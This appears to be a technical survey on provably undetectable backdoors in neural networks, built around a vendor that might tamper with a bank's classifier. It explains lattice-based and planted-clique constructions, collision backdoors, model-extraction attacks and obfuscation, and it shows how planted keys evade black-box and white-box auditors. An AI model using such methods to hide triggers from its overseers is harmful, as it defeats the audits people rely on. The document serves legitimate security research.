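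No efficient learner can query *f*_*s* and then predict its value on a new random string 70% of the time. If one could, an examiner could run it on an unknown function and check its prediction on one new string. The prediction would be right 70% of the time for *f*_*s* but only half the time for a coin-toss function, whose earlier answers carry no information about the new one. The examiner could therefore tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition. The same reasoning rules out any noticeable edge over 50%.

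A neural network takes real numbers, however, and a learner might query it at points that correspond to no bit string. The proof reads a positive coordinate as 1 and a negative one as 0. A ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1, so its first layer uses a ramp *R*(*t*), which rises steadily from 0 at *t* = −δ to 1 at *t* = δ, where δ is now a small width. On the ramp, the network for *f*_*s* receives fractions in place of bits, and its output there might leak something about the key. To cover this region the network also computes a bump *B*(*t*), which equals 1 when *t* is within δ of zero and falls to 0 at a distance of 2δ. The whole network is

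*g*_*s*(*z*) = max(0, *f*_*s*(*R*(*z*₁), …, *R*(*z*_*d*)) − *B*(*z*₁) − … − *B*(*z*_*d*)).

The neurons that compute *f*_*s* are also built from ramps, so the output of *f*_*s* stays between 0 and 1 even when its inputs are fractions. If any coordinate lies within δ of zero, the bumps sum to at least 1, so *g*_*s* outputs 0. Otherwise every ramp gives an exact bit. In both cases, *g*_*s*(*z*) equals the value of *f*_*s* on the signs of *z*, minus the sum of the bumps, or zero if that difference is negative. The ramp and the outer maximum add two layers, so a pseudorandom function with four hidden layers gives a network with six.

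Suppose an efficient learner can learn *g*_*s* from queries to a squared error of 1/16. This is a modest target, since always answering 1/2 gives an error of about 1/4. An attacker who can query only *f*_*s* runs this learner and answers its queries. For each point *z*, the attacker takes the signs of its coordinates, queries *f*_*s* on those bits, subtracts the bumps, which do not involve the key, and replaces a negative result with zero. Every answer is exact, so the learner returns a predictor *h* that meets the 1/16 target.

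To predict *f*_*s* on a new random string, the attacker draws *d* numbers from the normal distribution and makes each one positive where the string has a 1 and negative where it has a 0. The resulting point *z* is Gaussian, as the learner requires. The attacker predicts 1 if *h*(*z*) is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. With δ = 1/(1000*d*), the chance that any coordinate falls within 2δ of zero is below 0.2%, and otherwise *g*_*s*(*z*) equals the bit the attacker is trying to predict. In that case, a wrong prediction means *h*(*z*) has a squared error of at least 1/4. Since the average squared error is at most 1/16, this happens at most a quarter of the time. The attacker is therefore right almost 75% of the time, which the first step showed to be impossible.

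The six-layer figure depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is closely related to the discrete logarithm problem. The assumption's status has been unclear since the announcements of December 2026. The LWE-based version avoids this uncertainty, but Chen and colleagues do not give its exact number of layers.

### Networks that nobody designed to be hard

Each of these theorems shows that a class contains some networks that no efficient algorithm can learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) states this limitation for its own result on gradient descent, noting that a hard target always exists even if most targets are easy. The theorems therefore do not establish that an ordinary trained network is hard to copy. A suspicious auditor still has reason to care about the worst case, because Snoogle chooses the weights and could include a pseudorandom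 function on purpose.

Several groups have asked whether hard-to-learn networks are rare. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) studied small networks whose first-layer weights are drawn at random before an adversary chooses the input distribution. They showed that most such networks are hard to learn to a squared error of 1/10, assuming that no efficient algorithm can tell certain random logical formulas from satisfiable ones. Under that assumption, no property that nearly all random weights share can make learning easy on every input distribution.

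Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, kept the inputs Gaussian and let an adversary choose the weights, but added random noise to every weight. With this noise, two-layer networks become easy to learn, using an algorithm published in 2021, but three-layer networks remain hard to learn if local pseudorandom generators exist. The hardness therefore does not depend on precisely chosen weights. However, the noise in this theorem can be very small, and a trained network need not resemble one with worst-case weights plus noise.

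Recent papers show that efficient algorithms can learn more kinds of networks than previously known. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) shows this for sums of ReLU neurons with positive output weights, which Chen and colleagues had listed as an open case. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses queries to recover the weights of certain deeper networks, in polynomial time when the depth is fixed. The neurons in these networks compute powers of a fixed degree, so a network of fixed depth is a polynomial of fixed degree, which is too simple to contain a pseudorandom function.

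The result closest to the models people use comes from Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. They consider a table with a row for every opening text and a column for every combination of continuation and next word. Each cell holds the logarithm of the probability the model gives that word after the opening text and continuation. They start from the observation that in real language models this table is close to low rank, meaning that a few basic patterns combine to give nearly every row. They prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any such model from queries that return these values. The class includes noisy parities, where the next symbol usually records whether a secret set of earlier bits has an odd number of ones. Nobody knows how to learn noisy parities efficiently from random samples, so the ability to choose queries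 matters.

This is good evidence that typical language models are easier to copy than the worst-case theorems might suggest. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the rank is only approximately low and a trigger that almost never occurs in text could easily fall within the approximation error.

Access to a model's intermediate steps may also help. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* notes that one simple kind of step-by-step model is hard to learn from final answers alone but can become easy to learn when the examples include the intermediate steps.

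### Attacks that recover the weights

Some attackers have gone beyond approximate copies. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) states their goal as finding weights that give the same output as the original model on every input. The weights need not be identical to the original's, since reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output.

These attacks look for points where a ReLU network's output bends. The output is made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off. With one hidden layer, the change in slope at a bend is proportional to that neuron's weights. If the slopes in two input directions change from (1, 4) to (3, 1) across the bend, the neuron's weights for those inputs are in the ratio 2 to −3. An attacker who finds a bend for every neuron can reconstruct the first layer and then work on the next.

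This is consistent with the theorem about queries, because the bumps in *g*_*s* cover every place where a bend inside *f*_*s* could show. The bends that remain visible depend on the key only through the ordinary answers of *f*_*s*, so measuring slopes tells the attacker nothing beyond what those answers reveal.

The attacks also have practical limits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that those that run in polynomial time typically need 64-bit arithmetic and fairly small or simple networks, and that they do not apply to the larger, 16-bit image networks it studies. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave their procedure privileged access to the target's gradients, hidden activity and parameters. On their largest test network, it recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the network used leaky ReLUs, a variant that never switches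 off completely, but none when it used ordinary ReLUs.

Researchers are removing some of the restrictions on these attacks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the network's layout. Other researchers have published a polynomial-time attack on models that return only a label, as the bank's does, though the title of a later paper questions whether that attack is "really polynomial".

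### What the bank may infer

If the bank tries to copy Snoogle's classifier and fails, it has no evidence of tampering, because an honest network may be just as hard to copy. A successful copy predicts the classifier's decisions on ordinary applications, which could help the bank study how the classifier treats different groups. Some defences that correct a model's answers at run time also depend on learnability. But agreement on ordinary inputs does not show that the two models work the same way, as Biswas and colleagues stress, and it does not rule out a backdoor. The bank also does not need a copy to check accuracy, since confirming that a model is nearly the best in its class (PAC verification) is a separate task from learning it.

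Only exact recovery could expose the backdoor, and it would give the bank only what an auditor with white-box access already has. The bank would still have to determine whether any input triggers bad behaviour. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can always answer such questions exactly, even after random noise has disturbed the weights, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

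## Inspecting the weights

An auditor can't detect Snoogle's signature check with any feasible number of queries, but can find it by reading the weights. To pass that inspection too, Snoogle needs weights that an honest trainer could have produced. In some networks, the trainer draws a whole layer of weights at random and never adjusts it, so an auditor expects that layer to look random. Snoogle then only has to choose weights for that layer that contain a secret but still look random.

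### A layer of random waves

The main white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns random Fourier feature networks, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. The network has one hidden layer of *m* neurons, and neuron *i* has a vector *g*_*i* of *d* numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution and a random shift *b*_*i* between 0 and 1. Its output is

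cos(2π(⟨*g*_*i*, *x*⟩ + *b*_*i*)),

where ⟨*g*_*i*, *x*⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a weight *w*_*i*, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Training sets only the weights *w*_*i*. The trainer may use any method for fitting a linear classifier, including methods designed to make the classifier robust.

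A cosine repeats, so each neuron's output depends only on the fractional part of ⟨*g*_*i*, *x*⟩ + *b*_*i*. The neuron outputs 0.81 if that sum is 0.10, 1.10 or 7.10, and −0.81 if it is 0.60 or 3.60, which are half a cycle further on. Suppose a vector *s* has an inner product with every *g*_*i* that is a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input flips the sign of every neuron's output, which flips the sign of the total and therefore reverses the answer. The vector *s* is then a backdoor key, and *x* + *s* is a trigger for *x*.

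An honestly trained network of the usual width almost certainly has no such vector of modest length, because the fractional parts of ⟨*g*_*i*, *s*⟩ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To plant one, Snoogle has to draw the *g*_*i* from a distribution other than the normal one, and the backdoor is undetectable only if no efficient test can distinguish the two.

### Continuous LWE

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) had already studied a suitable distribution in *Continuous LWE*. In ordinary LWE, the secret is a list of whole numbers, and the attacker sees noisy equations involving them. In the continuous version, the secret is a direction, given by a unit vector *u*. The attacker sees normally distributed vectors *y*, each paired with the fractional part of *k*⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e*, where *e* is a little Gaussian noise of width β. A larger *k* makes this value wrap around more often as *y* moves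 along the secret direction.

A closely related problem uses only the vectors for which that fractional part is near some fixed value, such as one half. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to *u*, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are 1/*k* apart and about β/*k* thick, so with *k* = 20 and β = 0.01 they are 0.05 apart and about 0.0005 thick. In every direction perpendicular to *u*, the vectors follow the ordinary normal distribution. If Snoogle draws the *g*_*i* from these pancakes, the vector *k* times *u* serves as the key, because its inner product with each *g*_*i* is close to a whole number plus one half.

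Anyone who knows *u* can measure the vectors along it and see the layers. Someone who measures along a direction more than about three degrees off sees mostly a smooth bell curve, because the spread in the other directions blurs the closely spaced layers. In 100 dimensions, it would take more than 10^120 trial directions to be sure of getting that close.

Standard statistics do not help much either. The many thin layers follow the bell curve so closely that the variance along *u* is almost exactly what it would be without them. Bruna and colleagues analysed the obvious test, which computes the covariance matrix of the vectors and looks for an unusual direction. They found that it takes time of the order of e^(*k*²), which is about 10^174 at *k* = 20. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes another attack, which fits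 polynomials of degree about *k*² and has the same problem. Both methods would be fast if *k* were small. The noise is also essential to the hardness, because without it a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors recovers the secret efficiently.

The evidence that every efficient attack fails, not only these, comes from a reduction. Each lattice has a dual lattice, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with every vector of the original lattice is a whole number. Suppose we are given a point *v* + *e*, where *v* is a dual vector and *e* is a small offset, and we have to find *e*. We take random vectors *y* from the original lattice and compute their inner products with the point, ⟨*y*, *v*⟩ + ⟨*y*, *e*⟩. Since ⟨*y*, *v*⟩ is a whole number, the fractional part depends only on ⟨*y*, *e*⟩. Adding Gaussian noise and rescaling gives a continuous LWE problem whose secret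 direction is that of *e*, so a fast solver for it would let us find the offset. A quantum procedure from Regev's work on LWE then uses the ability to find such offsets to produce short lattice vectors.

Bruna and colleagues used this route to prove that an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice, provided *k* is at least 2√*d* and *k*/β is at most polynomial in *d*. The theorem also applies to solvers that detect a hidden direction without finding it, and to the Gaussian pancakes.

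Because the reduction is quantum, a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems would remove this evidence that continuous LWE is hard, even if ordinary computers still could not solve those problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) gives a direct classical reduction from ordinary LWE to continuous LWE. An auditor who could solve continuous LWE on an ordinary computer could therefore also solve LWE on one.

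### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

Suppose an auditor has an efficient program that reads an entire random Fourier feature network and its training data, and accepts honestly trained networks 5 percentage points more often than backdoored ones. Someone attacking a lattice problem could use that program as follows.

The attacker receives *m* vectors and must decide whether they are normal or come from pancakes. The attacker uses them as *g*₁ to *g*_*m*, draws the shifts *b*_*i* at random, trains the weights *w*_*i* as an honest trainer would, and gives the finished network to the auditor's program. The result is an honest network if the vectors are normal, and the network Snoogle would have delivered if they come from pancakes. The program therefore distinguishes the two kinds of vector with an advantage of 0.05, which is enough to solve the lattice problem. The attacker doesn't need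 the key, because training uses only the vectors.

The argument applies to any efficient inspection, including methods that nobody has thought of yet. Earlier researchers had proposed using spectral methods to detect backdoors by looking for unusual directions in a network's internal data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these methods must fail here unless they also break lattice cryptography. The honest and tampered networks are only computationally indistinguishable, so an auditor with unlimited time would succeed by trying directions until one revealed the layers.

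In this construction, Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It can hand over a full record of them without revealing the tampering, because no efficient test distinguishes them from properly drawn ones. To rule out tampering, the bank would need a guarantee about how Snoogle drew the numbers, which some zero-knowledge proofs of training aim to provide.

The backdoor works on any input whose total is not extremely close to zero, and the change to the input can be small. The key described so far has length at least 2√*d* and alters every coordinate, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that Snoogle can confine the pancakes to a small random selection of coordinates and fill the others with ordinary noise. When *d* is 10,000, their formulas allow a key of length 20 that alters 100 coordinates. By comparison, they say naturally occurring adversarial examples need changes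 of length around √*d*, which here is 100. The smaller key makes the backdoor less secure, because the secret direction now lies in a space of 100 dimensions and the auditor faces a lattice problem of roughly that size rather than one in 10,000 dimensions.

### ReLU neurons and sparse PCA

The same paper sketches a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, again with random weights that are not trained. The network compares the average output of its neurons with a threshold. The tampered weight vectors have slightly more variance along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input coordinates. Finding such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Adding a multiple of the secret direction to an input makes the neurons' inputs vary more widely. A ReLU cuts off the negative values and keeps the positive ones, so the average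 rises past the threshold. The backdoor can therefore turn a refusal into an approval, but not the reverse.

Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and a secret direction that involves 200 inputs and along which the weights have variance 1.5 instead of 1. In an honest network of that size, chance alone produces some direction with a measured variance of nearly 4, so the secret direction does not stand out. Checking the inputs one at a time reveals little either, because the weight variance for each of the 200 rises by only 0.0025, and sampling error is about 0.014. If the direction involved only five inputs, the rise would be 0.1 for each, and an auditor could spot them individually. The undetectability claim therefore depends on the sizes, and for suitable sizes it relies on the planted clique assumption.

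### Where the 2022 constructions fall short

Both constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then left unchanged. Most training starts from random weights and then adjusts all of them, and the proofs do not show that a planted direction would survive those adjustments. Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and leave this question open.

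In the Fourier construction, anyone who has both an original application and its altered version can recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version. The bank could then compute the inner product of the key with every *g*_*i* and detect the tampering, because all the results are close to half-integers.

Another weakness is that the 2022 definition requires that the key holder can change any answer, but not that other people can't. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later observed that in the continuous LWE construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. This does not affect undetectability. Undetectability implies that the same attack works about equally well on honest networks, because an attack that succeeded noticeably more often on tampered ones would be an efficient detector.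 So a bank that uses this kind of network is exposed to outsiders whether or not Snoogle cheated, and Snoogle has gained little by cheating.

### Three conditions on a deep network

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues aimed to hide backdoors in many-layered networks, even from auditors with unlimited computing time. They also aimed to give the key holder a provable advantage over everyone else. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions.

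The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix *A* with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is much smaller than *n* and every entry comes from the standard normal distribution. This compresses the *n* input numbers into *m* random combinations. Engineers already use such matrices to shrink data because they roughly preserve the distances between data points, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

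The remaining layers can be trained freely but must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that if two points are a distance *r* apart when they enter these layers, they are between *ar* and *br* apart when they leave, for some fixed positive *a* and *b*. The ratio *b*/*a* is called the distortion. Other researchers have imposed the upper limit to make networks more robust. The lower limit is more restrictive. It rules out ordinary ReLU neurons and any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because both can send different points to the same place, but it allows leaky ReLUs.

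Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, as the pixels of an ordinary digital image are.

The bank's loan classifier fails the second condition because it reduces its input to a single yes or no. The best fit is an embedding model, which turns an image or document into a list of numbers so that other software can compare items by distance.

### Collisions and backdoor strength

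The backdoor in these networks produces collisions, pairs of distinct inputs with nearly equal outputs. The key is a vector *z* whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and the planted matrix *A* maps it almost to zero. Since *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, the inputs *x* and *x* + *z* look almost the same after the first layer, and the later layers cannot amplify the difference much. A collision is a less familiar kind of adversarial example, in which a large change to the input barely changes the output. If a company used such a model to detect altered copies of its images, the key holder could change every pixel of an image and the software would still report a match. The key does not let its holder choose the output, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger forms of control are possible.

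Backdoor strength measures how much advantage the key gives its holder. The key holder can change any input *x* to *x* + *z* and be sure that the two outputs are at most δ₀ apart. Without the key, any efficient algorithm given the full model has only a negligible chance of finding even one pair of inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other. The backdoor strength is δ₁/δ₀. If it is above 1, the key holder can produce pairs of inputs with closer outputs than anyone else can efficiently find. The 2022 Fourier construction has a strength below 1.

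The theorem states that a cheating trainer can modify any efficient training procedure for such networks so that two things hold. The total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored model, with all weights included, is about √(*m*/*n*), and the strength is at least about

2^(*n*/*m*) / (distortion × √(*nm*)).

With *n* = 1,000 inputs and *m* = 10 rows, the distance is √0.01 = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An auditor with unlimited computing time and an even chance of receiving either kind of model could then guess correctly at most 55% of the time. The numerator of the strength is 2^100, or about 10^30, and √(*nm*) is 100, so the strength is about 10^28 when there is no distortion. Depth reduces the strength. A common setting for leaky ReLUs multiplies negative values by 0.01, so each layer can multiply the distortion by 100, and five layers could reduce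 the strength to about 10^18. These figures only indicate scale, because the theorem describes how the quantities grow and gives no guarantee at this exact size.

The theorem's bound on the distance needs no hardness assumption, but its bound on what outsiders can do assumes that worst-case lattice problems are hard. If an outsider finds a collision between *x*₁ and *x*₂, then *Ax*₁ and *Ax*₂ must already be close, because the later layers cannot shrink distances much. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is then a whole-number vector that *A* sends nearly to zero. Earlier work had shown that efficiently finding such vectors for random normal matrices would solve lattice problems, and the planted matrix is close enough to a random one for the same conclusion to hold.

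If someone found a fast algorithm for lattice problems, an auditor could use it to detect the 2022 Fourier backdoor. The 2026 backdoor would stay as hard to detect as before, but outsiders might be able to find collisions as good as the key holder's, so the key could no longer give its holder an advantage.

### Why the number of solutions must concentrate

An honest trainer draws *A* at random. A cheating trainer picks a random key *z* first, then draws a matrix from among those that map *z* close to zero. The resulting matrix is not perfectly random, even though the key was, because some matrices have more possible keys than others.

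Call a vector of +1s and −1s a solution for *A* if *A* sends it close enough to zero, and let *N*(*A*) be the number of solutions. A matrix with twice as many solutions fits twice as many choices of key, so the cheating trainer is twice as likely to draw it. Imagine that only two matrices existed, with 2 and 4 solutions. The honest trainer would draw each half the time, and the cheating trainer would draw them one third and two thirds of the time, for a total variation distance of 1/6. With 99 and 101 solutions instead, the distance would be only 0.005. The backdoor is well hidden if nearly all matrices have nearly the same number of solutions, which is what it means for the number to concentrate. In the notation of the proof, the distance is at most

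√(½ ln(E[*N*²] / E[*N*]²)),

where E denotes the average over honest matrices. If *N* never varied, the ratio would be 1 and the distance zero.

The same count explains why the strength grows as 2^(*n*/*m*). There are 2^*n* candidate vectors, and a solution must give a result close to zero in all *m* rows. If a single row does so with probability *q*, an honest matrix has 2^*n* × *q*^*m* solutions on average. When *q* is well below 2^(−*n*/*m*), this average is far below 1. An honest matrix would then usually have no solution, and an auditor with unlimited time could expose the tampering by finding one. Snoogle can therefore make its collisions tighter by a factor of only about 2^(*n*/*m*) before the statistical guarantee fails. When *q* is above 2^(−*n*/*m*), honest matrices have solutions too, so the existence of a key is not evidence against the trainer.

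Most of the new mathematics in the paper shows that *N* concentrates. In ordinary cryptography this usually follows from algebraic symmetry, and in some schemes every instance has exactly the same number of solutions. A neural network works with real numbers, where similar inputs have similar outputs, so whether one vector is a solution affects the chance that others are. Bogdanov and colleagues found that most of the variation comes from pairs of vectors that are almost at right angles, rather than from nearly identical pairs. Each such pair is only slightly correlated, but nearly all pairs are of this kind. For a pair with correlation ρ, the chance that both are solutions is greater than for independent vectors by a factor of at most (1 − ρ²)^(−*m*/2). Typically ρ² is about 1/*n*, so the factor is about 1 + *m*/(2*n*). With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 10 it is 1.005, so this effect makes the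 number of solutions vary by about 7% from one matrix to another.

An auditor can detect some of this variation by squaring every entry of the matrix and adding up the results. For an honest matrix with 10 rows and 1,000 columns, the sum is 10,000 on average. In a planted matrix, each row has almost no component along the key, which lowers each row's expected total by about 1 and the average sum to 9,990. But the sum naturally varies by about 141 in either direction, so a shortfall of 10 gives the auditor an advantage of only about 0.03. The paper proves that no test, however slow, can do better than this one by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

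The advantage is small, but unlike the advantage in the 2022 constructions, it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. This helps an auditor who sees many models, but not a bank that buys only one. Suppose Snoogle delivered 1,800 models of this size, each with its own key. The combined shortfall would be 18,000, about three times the natural variation in the combined sum, and the auditor would have good grounds for suspicion.

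### Small experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. The fixed first layer compresses the 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a penalty during training keeps the later layers from distorting distances too much. A simple classifier using the model's output recognised the type of clothing about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. A network can therefore still learn something useful under the three conditions.

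In one example they added an enlarged version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The model placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot. They had to make all the pictures greyer to keep the altered pixels within the permitted range, and this lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. They describe this as a proof of concept and did not calculate the total variation distance. The formulas give no useful guarantee at these sizes, because √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8.

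A separate test measured how well outsiders can do against a single planted layer with *n* = 100. Three algorithms searched for vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1 that the matrix sends close to zero. With 10 rows, the shortest output they found had length 0.03, compared with 1.6 × 10^−10 using the key. With 30 rows, the lengths were 0.13 and 3.3 × 10^−10. The key was a few hundred million times better, which the paper rounds to a strength of about 10^9. A fourth algorithm, the lattice method that solves noiseless continuous LWE, recovers the key if the collisions are too tight. In trials with *n* up to 50, it failed once the collisions were loose enough, and Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make it fail at larger sizes.

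These keys are far tighter than the theorem allows. With 10 rows and 100 columns, 2^(−*n*/*m*) is about a thousandth, so an honest matrix would almost certainly have no solution near 10^−10, and an auditor with unlimited time could tell a planted matrix from an honest one. The paper suggests that efficient auditors still could not, but does not prove this. Its evidence is that a standard normality test found nothing unusual in any row of a planted matrix. This is weak evidence because each row is ordinary noise except along one direction, and a normality test that ignores direction is unlikely to detect the exception.

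### The key as a proof of ownership

An honest company can also use the same theorem to show that a rival is selling its model. If the company planted a key *z* in the model, it can publish *z*, and anyone can run the model on *z* and on the all-zero vector to check that the outputs are almost identical. Nobody else could have found such a vector efficiently, so whoever produces it presumably trained the model. The check requires only black-box access, and planting the key hardly changes the model's behavior.

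Publishing *z* works as proof only once, because everyone then knows it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the company could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a suitable vector, and could repeat this proof as often as it liked. They expect such proofs to be practical because the check is so simple. Their guarantee covers the model as delivered, but not a copy whose first layer a thief has altered.

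A captured trigger can give an auditor evidence of a backdoor that the weights cannot. An honest matrix has solutions too, but an honest trainer would not know one. If investigators find Snoogle's customers using inputs that collide almost exactly with others, somebody planted the key. As with the Fourier backdoor, one trigger and the original input are together enough to reveal that key.

### How the theorems compare

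The table sets the white-box theorems beside the signature theorem.

| Theorem | Auditor's access | Assumption | Architecture | Indistinguishability | What the key does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Any model whose inputs can hold a signature | Computational | Sets the answer |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | White-box | Short lattice vectors are hard to approximate, even for quantum computers | One hidden layer of cosine neurons with fixed random weights | Computational | Reverses the answer |
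| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | White-box | Planted clique is hard | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons with fixed random weights | Computational | Turns −1 into +1 |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | White-box | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for strength | Any depth; fixed random compressing first layer, bi-Lipschitz later layers, whole-number inputs | Statistical, at distance about √(*m*/*n*) | Keeps the output nearly unchanged |

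Each white-box theorem in the table requires a layer of random weights that training does not change. If the bank's model has such a layer and meets the other conditions, no efficient certifier can reliably tell the tampered version from the honestly trained one. Many models in commercial use have no such layer, because their trainers adjust every weight, so these proofs do not establish whether tampering with those models can be detected. Constructions based on program obfuscation work for other architectures but require much more computation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, but acknowledges that the 2022 proofs do not carry over directly to its construction, because the weights of a trained network follow an unknown distribution.

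## Obfuscation and the limits of reading a program

The signature backdoor works in almost any model, but an auditor who reads the weights can find the signature check. Snoogle could get past that auditor too if it could scramble a finished network so that it still ran correctly but nobody could work out how. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, and have thought about such a "one-way compiler" since at least 1976, according to Jain, Lin and Sahai in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*. Programmers already write unreadable code by hand and hold contests for it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, reprints the 1998 winner of one contest, a Morse code translator that looks like random punctuation. But a patient reader can still work out how such a program works, and cryptographers want a method with a proof that no efficient reader can.

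### The virtual black box

Ideally, having the scrambled program would be no more useful than being able to run it. In 2001 Barak and colleagues turned this aim into a definition. An obfuscator *O* takes a circuit *C*, which is a program built from logic gates, and returns a circuit *O*(*C*) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. It is a virtual black box if, for every efficient reader *A* of the scrambled circuit, there is an efficient examiner *S* who can only query *C* and for whom the difference

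|Pr[*A* accepts *O*(*C*)] − Pr[*S* accepts after querying *C*]|

is negligible in the size of *C*. Since *A* and *S* each give a yes-or-no verdict, the definition asks only that *O*(*C*) hide every yes-or-no fact about *C* that queries cannot reveal.

An obfuscator like this would make white-box access no more useful to the bank than query access. If honest trainers and Snoogle both obfuscated their models, an auditor who read the models still could not tell Snoogle's from an honest one, because the signature theorem shows that queries cannot distinguish the two.

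### Running a program on its own text

Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists for all programs. Their proof uses the fact that anyone with a program's text, however scrambled, can give it to another program as input.

Let α and β be two random 128-bit strings. Program *C* returns β when its input is α and all zeros otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. A reader with scrambled copies of both programs can feed *C* to *D* and get 1. Replacing *C* with a program *Z* that always returns zeros gives 0, so the reader can always tell *C* from *Z*.

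An examiner who can only query the programs cannot efficiently tell *C* from *Z*, because they differ only on the input α, which each query hits with probability 2^−128. The examiner may also submit programs to *D*, but has no copy of *C* to submit, and any other program returns β on α with probability only 2^−128. So every reader of the code can determine a yes-or-no fact that no efficient examiner can determine from queries alone.

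To get a counterexample with one program instead of two, Barak and colleagues combine *C* and *D* and add an input bit that selects which of them runs. The reader sets the bit to 0 to get a working copy of *C* and to 1 to get *D*, then proceeds as before.

The argument needs a change for circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length and the scrambled program may be too long to feed into its own second half. Barak and colleagues therefore change *D* so that it outputs the bits of α in encrypted form, performs logical operations on encrypted bits, and reports whether an encrypted result equals β. The reader can then work through the scrambled *C* gate by gate, using *D* for each operation. An examiner can request the same operations but does not know which gates to follow. This argument needs secure encryption, which exists if one-way functions do. An efficient obfuscator would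 imply that one-way functions exist, so the proof that efficient obfuscators are impossible needs no unproven assumption.

The result also covers obfuscators that preserve the function only approximately. If problems such as factoring are hard, it extends to circuits with a constant number of layers of threshold gates, which resemble simple neurons, so considering only shallow networks does not avoid the problem. But Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and a loan classifier does not need to test other programs for secret strings. Their theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but leaves open whether some useful programs can be hidden this well.

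### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

The same researchers proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Suppose one program approves applicants who have a job and savings, or a job and a guarantor. Another approves applicants who have a job and also have savings or a guarantor. The rules are equivalent, but the first takes three logic gates and the second takes two, so we add an idle gate to the second to make them the same size. After iO is applied to one of them, nobody can efficiently tell which version the programmer wrote.

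Someone reading an obfuscated program may still be able to work out the rule it computes. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes an obfuscator that perfectly satisfies the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) but is far too slow to use. It searches all circuits of the original's size and returns the first one, in dictionary order, that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits of equal size therefore give the same output, which does not depend on which one the programmer started with. But that output could be easy to read. iO hides how the programmer wrote the function, but it is not guaranteed to hide anything that every equivalent program of that size reveals.

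Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides as much as any obfuscator can, apart from differences in size. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits this result to Goldwasser and Rothblum, who showed that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation. Suppose some equivalent program *P* conceals a secret well. If the original program is padded to the size of *P* and obfuscated with iO, the result is indistinguishable from iO applied to *P*. Anyone holding *P* could apply iO to it, so the obfuscated original reveals no more than *P* does.

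### Assumptions and cost

For years nobody knew whether efficient iO could rest on established assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built it for all polynomial-size circuits from four of them. The first two are LWE and learning parity with noise, a relative of LWE in which most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. The other two are the security of a local pseudorandom generator, the tool behind Daniely and Vardi's hardness results, and a version of decisional Diffie–Hellman for groups with an extra operation called a pairing. All four must hold against attackers with considerably more than polynomial time.

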